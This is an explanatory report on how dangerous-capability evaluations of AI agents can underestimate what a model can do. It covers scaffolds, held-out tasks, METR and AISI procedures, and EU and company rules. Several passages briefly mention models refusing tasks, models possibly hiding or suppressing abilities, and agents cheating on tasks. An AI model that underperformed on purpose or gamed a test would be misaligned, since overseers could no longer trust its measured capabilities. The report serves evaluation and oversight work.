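The best case for reassurance needs a history of attempts. Suppose competent testers have tried 20 quite different scaffolds, the memory among them, and none has beaten the plain agent by a meaningful amount. If testers and attackers draw their scaffolds from the same pool, the best one is equally likely to be any of those that either group tries. The probability that the attackers find it is

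m / (n + m),

where n is the number of scaffolds the testers tried and m the number the attackers will try. With two scaffolds tested, an attacker who tries five has a 71% chance of beating both. With 20 tested, the chance is 20%. Thousands of users will almost certainly find something better, but if all 20 scores were close together, it will probably be only slightly better.

The formula understates the risk from attackers who use methods invented after the test, because those methods come from a different pool than the ones tested. A score far below the threshold leaves more margin for gains from such methods. The best-documented gains with a sound starting scaffold and a well-trained model were 8 to 29 points, so a score of 5% is more reassuring when the threshold is 60% than when it is 20%.

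Flat compute curves are a second kind of support, but only if the agent uses its budget. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) gave two open models up to 2,000 turns to develop exploits for known software flaws, and the agents themselves ended more than 90% of runs before the limit. The paper also compared three conditions on 21 tasks for one of the models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The score is the share of 16 progress levels that the agent reached in at least one of three runs, averaged over the tasks.

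| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent may stop when it chooses | 32.4% |
| The scaffold prompts it to continue | 53.3% |
| The scaffold prompts it to continue and manages its memory better | 67.0% |

Even the agents that kept going soon made little progress. With the other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average gain was 1.57 levels between turns 101 and 200, and 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. The better memory still raised the scores of both models, so a tester who took this plateau for the model's ceiling would have been wrong. A flat curve is evidence that more budget would add little in that scaffold, but other scaffolds may level off higher.

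Transcripts can supply the most specific evidence, far more than a score of zero. If an agent reaches the same step in every scaffold, understands what it requires, tries several sensible methods and gets the same piece of reasoning wrong, the model probably lacks a skill. The agent's own judgment that it can't go further is not enough to show this. Kang and colleagues found that when an agent's notes declared some level of progress impossible, the agent went on to reach that level in the same run 10.6% of the time with DeepSeek and 13.7% with MiMo.

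The error also has to recur across scaffolds before a reader can attribute it to the model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* sorts 56 failures at reproducing research results by cause. In 18 of them the agent computed the wrong quantity, which looks like a gap in understanding, but 14 of the 18 happened in CORE-Agent. All six failures to install the necessary software happened in OpenCode. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 20 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 37 in Codex CLI. Someone who read only the CORE-Agent transcripts could have blamed the model for failures that mostly disappeared in another scaffold.

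When all of this evidence agrees, a lower score after adding a memory is mildly reassuring, because one more serious attempt has failed to improve on the best result. Most of the reassurance still comes from the earlier attempts.

Kaur argues that critics are wrong to dismiss all clean results. If a model produces a harmful output in 1% of independent trials, it has less than a 5% chance of producing none in 299, so 299 clean trials are good evidence against a rate that high. For a rate of one in a thousand, the same confidence takes almost 3,000 trials. Dangerous-capability tests with a few dozen long runs can therefore rule out frequent success in the tested scaffold, but not the occasional success that may be enough for an attacker.

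### The model, the deployed agent and the attacker

The 20% score supports some claims much better than others. If a company deploys the agent with its memory and doesn't let users change the scaffold, 20% is a direct estimate of how often the agent would complete similar tasks if asked.

The relevant score for an attacker is the best one that their skills, money and access allow. In the experiment with 33 Cybench tasks, the Claude Code scaffold cost $5,122 to run and the Codex scaffold cost $1,713, for the same 15 tasks. Codex and GCAI together covered all 17 for $2,992. Someone with $2,000 could have afforded the 15 but not the 17, and would have had to know in advance to choose Codex.

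*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) builds this dependence into its claim. It sorts attackers into tiers, and the claim is that the AI system would not let an attacker in one tier perform as well as one in a higher tier. A low score might support that claim for hobbyists but not for a criminal group with its own engineers.

A claim about the model covers every scaffold, budget and form of training that anyone could feasibly use. It is the hardest claim to support, and a single ablation provides almost no evidence for it. The table applies these distinctions to common results.

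| Result | Valid conclusion | Invalid conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes a dangerous task without cheating | The model can do it under the test's conditions | It would succeed as often against a defended target |
| A memory lowers the score from 35% to 20%, with enough runs to exclude chance | This memory hurts this agent on these tasks; the lower bound stays at 35% | The model is less capable than it seemed |
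| The agent fails in one scaffold | The ability is less likely, by an amount that depends on the detection rate | The model lacks the ability |
| A weaker scaffold solves tasks that a better one repeatedly fails | An attacker who can try both can solve more than either score suggests | The weaker scaffold is irrelevant to the risk |
| The best of four scaffolds scores 26.6% on 40 tasks | It is worth testing on fresh tasks | It will solve 26.6% of similar tasks |
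| The score stops rising as the budget grows | More budget adds little in that scaffold | No scaffold would do better |
| The deployed agent scores 20% | That agent would complete about 20% of similar tasks | An attacker who can change the scaffold could do no better |
| A strong red team fails with varied scaffolds, large budgets and fine-tuning, and its methods work on positive controls | Less capable attackers probably can't get the model to do the task at present | Nobody ever will, or the model can't be hiding the ability |

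## How should evaluators and rules guard against underestimation?

A tester who sees a low score can justify either accepting it or improving the agent further, whichever is more convenient. Published elicitation procedures limit that freedom by fixing many of the choices before testers see any scores. Rules for developers increasingly call for the same elicitation effort, but few are legally binding, and outsiders can check only part of the work.

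### Baselines, held-out tasks and failures

AISI spent two months standardising how its teams run elicitation experiments and put the result into a checklist. Researchers first establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, and run a pilot study. While they improve the agent, they look for egregious failures to fix, check that it uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. Afterwards they use a common format to report what worked and what failed. If they report that a memory component lowered the score, the next team could avoid building the same one into its agent.

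Testers also need to keep the tasks they use to improve an agent apart from those they use to score it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, draws on AISI's protocol and suggests a three-way split:

- two to five tasks for exploring by hand
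- 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which testers don't look at until the tuning is finished

The guidance doesn't formally cover agent tests, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. The split is hard to follow with a small set of hacking tasks. With 40 tasks, only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score, so each would move it by 8 to 12.5 percentage points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. A tester with 40 good tasks could instead tune the agent on other, public tasks and keep all 40 for the score.

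METR's guidelines for testers concentrate on what to do when the agent fails. METR sorts failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | During development | On the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
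| Tradeoff | A summary of earlier steps saves space but loses information | Fix the most common cases, or choose to treat it as spurious | Leave what remains, unless treating it as spurious |

A memory tool that fails could belong in any row. If a bug empties the notes file, the failure is spurious. If the notes help on long tasks but mislead the model on short ones, the failure reflects a tradeoff. If the model can't use information from earlier in its context, the limitation is real for now, though a better scaffold might overcome it.

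Under METR's March 2024 guidelines, testers keep improving the agent until they have dealt with all the major kinds of failure or, if new kinds keep appearing, with the five most important. They then run the final test, read every run that fell short of full marks and write down why. A third party can check those explanations against the transcripts. METR says reruns should not lower the total score, and it treats a significant fall as evidence of gaming. When it published the guidelines, METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it called them reasoned guesses.

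### The safety margin

At the end of testing, METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. The margin allows for improvements that other people make after the test. METR's guidelines give no figure for it, but METR published separate research to help set one. In its example protocol, METR (2024) makes the adjustment depend on the decision being made. For example, a developer planning to publish a model's weights has to allow for fine-tuning by others.

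The size of the margin can determine the outcome. Suppose the agent without the memory solves 28 of 80 tasks (35%), with a 95% interval of about 25% to 45%, and the capability threshold is 50%. The whole interval is below the threshold, but the best-documented gains from further elicitation were 8 to 29 points, and adding even 8 points to the top of the interval brings it to 53%. Testers should therefore choose the margin before they see the score.

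If the interval includes the threshold, METR's protocol has testers either rerun all the tasks until the interval excludes the threshold or treat the model as above it. With few tasks, more runs may not narrow the interval enough, which leaves only the second option.

### A memory ablation from plan to publication

Combined, these procedures give a tester the following plan for the memory in the opening example.

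1. **Write the plan first.** State whether the result is meant to describe a product or an attacker. List the scaffolds, the budgets, the number of runs and the size of drop that would change a decision. The International Network recommends agreeing on the experiments and a draft report before testers start working with the model.
2. **Run a pilot.** Try both versions on a few exploratory tasks and compare the plain agent's score with published ones. A large discrepancy may mean that the company hosting the model is serving a degraded version of it.
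3. **Improve both versions on the tuning tasks.** Record each change, the reason for it and its effect. If the plain agent has had months of work and the memory an afternoon, the comparison will favour the plain agent.
4. **Freeze both versions and run them on the same held-out tasks,** with budgets large enough that neither runs out.
5. **Read the failed runs from both versions, fix the spurious faults, and rerun everything.** Rerunning only the failures would give the agent a second chance on those tasks without exposing its lucky successes to the same test.
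6. **Publish the drop with its uncertainty,** along with the best score, the faults found, the cost and the scaffolds that did not help.

Suppose that on 80 held-out tasks the plain agent solves 28 and the agent with the memory solves 16. The agent with the memory fails 16 tasks that the plain agent solved and solves four that the plain agent failed. The drop is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 25. The tester then finds in the transcripts that a bug sometimes emptied the notes file, fixes it, and reruns both versions. The plain agent again solves 28, and the agent with the memory now solves 21, failing 11 that the plain agent solved and solving four that it failed. The drop is now about 9 points, and chance could explain it, because the 95% interval runs from a gain of half a point to a loss of 18.

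Testers can use software to help read large numbers of transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use. In October 2026 the institute listed Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators find the parts of a run worth reading closely. If a language model reads the transcripts first, the International Network advises checking a sample of its labels against human labels.

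### What the European Union requires

The most detailed requirements are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that adopt its *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in full risk assessments. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and must also match the conditions in which they expect customers to use it, including the scaffold and tools.

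A company that plans to sell an agent whose memory hurts its performance therefore has to test the agent with the memory, to match the product, and also without the memory if a plausible attacker would remove it.

The chapter also says that, for good elicitation, testing teams should get enough computing power for long runs and reruns, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineers to fix bugs or refusals that artificially lower the score. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. Signatories must also normally bring in independent evaluators.

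A company can skip outside testing of a new model if it is "similarly safe" to an earlier one that has already passed. Among other things, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, so a scaffold that suits the earlier model better could help the new one qualify. The chapter partly guards against this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, but like METR's guidelines, it doesn't give a number.

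The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies can also demonstrate compliance in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

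### Company policies and American guidance

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is less specific than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI promises to use the best available scaffolds. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe against attackers of a given strength. For the most serious biological threats, the attackers it has in mind are a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates.

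This flexibility lets Anthropic adopt better tests as soon as they exist, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of an earlier 2026 version of the policy, Zvi identifies flexibility as its fundamental design principle.

A more specific promise does not guarantee better testing either. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of the policy and reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began tracking such gaps. It also could not confidently establish the safety buffer that the old policy required, because its techniques could not predict how much more capable a larger model would be.

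The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about elicitation for one leading model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported using scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts. Google DeepMind, for example, gave its model 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI did not specify which tests used which scaffolds and prompts, so readers cannot tell whether an unsuitable scaffold lowered a particular score. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned", though some of them may have done work they did not report.

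US federal guidance is also voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the standards agency NIST, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft called AI 800-2. The International Network refers testers to that draft for advice on elicitation and scaffold design. NIST has published a companion document on measuring uncertainty in scores. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a further draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests, including tests of agents.

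Some state laws bind developers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Where a law relies on such frameworks, the quality of elicitation may still depend on what each company chose to put in its framework.

| Text | What it specifies about elicitation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, safety chapter | Scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, prompts and computing power; at least the abilities of likely attackers | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with a binding law |
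| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | The best available scaffolds and a model that rarely refuses | Company policy |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Attackers' skills and resources, including stolen or modified weights; the choice of tests stays open | Voluntary company policy |
| NIST, draft AI 800-2 | Improving performance before scoring; scaffold design | Draft for voluntary use |
| International Network | Prompts, reasoning effort, safeguards and separate tuning tasks | Voluntary guidance; agent tests formally excluded |

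### Relying on the developer's word

Even a careful outside evaluator may have to trust the developer about elicitation. In November 2025, METR spent two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert 2 hours 42 minutes.

METR checked for underestimation in several ways. It allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, well within the original interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It also raised the estimate for the older GPT-5 by a similar proportion, so those tasks had not obscured an unusual jump in ability.

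METR also tried two other scaffolds. The estimate was under an hour with OpenAI's Codex. A simple scaffold that compacts its history also appeared to do worse than METR's usual one. METR could not run all three on exactly the same tasks, and the compacting scaffold had received much less development. METR reported the result from its usual scaffold. An evaluator who had tried only Codex would have reported less than 40% of that figure.

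METR could not find out by doing more runs whether OpenAI knew a better method, so it relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions. OpenAI stated that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

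The assurance about techniques is useful because a developer usually knows its own model best, but it is narrow. A tool that helped moderately might not count as drastic, and the statement can't cover methods OpenAI had not yet discovered.

METR was also short of time. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and it collected its main results again. Two days later it sent OpenAI a preliminary report. The evaluation took about half as long as is appropriate for most tests under the EU's safety chapter.

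OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. According to METR, both organizations informally understood that this review was about confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR's guidelines suggest testing such assurances later by having another team try to improve the score substantially, and by comparing the abilities evaluators projected with those eventually observed. If the other team quickly finds a much better scaffold, readers will know to add a larger margin the next time the developer gives the same assurance.

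### What published results leave out

Readers can't judge whether a scaffold lowered a score if the report barely describes the scaffold. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on the same benchmark differed by about ten points. The reports had used different scaffolds, and neither gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

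Despite the title, only eight of the twelve papers introduce agent benchmarks, and the other four introduce older tests of single answers. Each paper received 1 for full disclosure in a category, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| What the paper should disclose | Average, eight agent papers | Average, four older tests |
|---|---|---|
| The exact benchmark, tasks and scoring program | 0.56 | 1.00 |
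| The scaffold and its environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| The model's settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures counted by cause | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Seven of the eight agent papers received half marks for the scaffold because they described it to some extent but did not identify the exact software environment in which the agent ran. By Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, this category slightly raises the agent papers' overall average, which would be 0.36 without it, although they suggest that it lowers the average. The agent papers scored lowest on cost and failures.

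Those two omissions matter most for a scaffold ablation, because they hide whether the agent ran out of budget or hit a bug.

One person scored all twelve papers in a single pass, and a second auditor might well have changed a few scores. The papers introduce benchmarks and are not safety reports, so they don't show how much developers disclose about dangerous-capability tests. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They recommend that scaffolds automatically save a record of each run, including the scaffold's version, tools, limits, date and tokens used. A reader could then compare the records of two runs in an ablation to confirm that only the memory had changed.

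### The costs of trying harder

Good elicitation takes money and time. METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. A single ablation costs much less. The earlier plan, with 38 tasks, two scaffolds and five runs of each, needs 380 runs. That comes to $3,800 at AISI's average of about $10 per run, or about $59,000 at the roughly $155 per run of the most expensive scaffold in the Cybench comparison. Neither figure includes staff or building the tasks. A company that spends millions on testing can afford this, but a small outside evaluator may have to choose which scaffolds to try. The International Network recommends small trial runs before expensive runs, to catch faults, and acknowledges that nobody has settled what evaluators with few resources should prioritise.

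More thorough tests may also have to be less frequent. Anthropic finished one round of tests in 2024 three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A longer interval makes it more likely that someone outside the company will publish a better scaffold between rounds. A fixed schedule is therefore not enough, and the AI Security Institute recommends testing again after such developments, including the release of new agent frameworks.

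Another objection is that publishing the results could help attackers. An ablation shows which scaffold works best, and a detailed report might save a criminal group weeks of work. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* weighs this risk against the benefits of publishing methods, which let outsiders find mistakes and other laboratories adopt good tests. Testers can reduce the conflict by publishing the size of the effect, its uncertainty and the budget, while giving the prompts and code only to regulators and trusted evaluators. Attackers gain little from reading that a memory made an agent worse, since they could learn this by switching the memory off, but a working attack scaffold is more valuable to them and deserves more protection.

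Strong elicitation can also produce scores that are too high, and a developer might then restrict a model that poses little danger. In an extreme example from its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had done. The result was about 10 hours, which no single agent with one attempt per task could come close to. METR points out that this method picks whichever agent was luckiest on each task and may count some cheating as success.

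METR's guidelines ask testers to look for mistaken successes as well as mistaken failures. If a model seems to have memorised a task, testers should exclude that task only if they have specific evidence, such as long passages that match a known solution. A high score is not enough, because otherwise a developer could lower the total by dismissing every success as memorised.

A false alarm also need not lead straight to burdensome restrictions. METR suggests setting cautious thresholds and, when a model crosses one, pausing to build a better test before adopting safeguards against a danger that may not exist. A developer under commercial pressure could design the new test to give the result it wants, so METR proposes that independent experts, and where possible the public, examine the test and its results.
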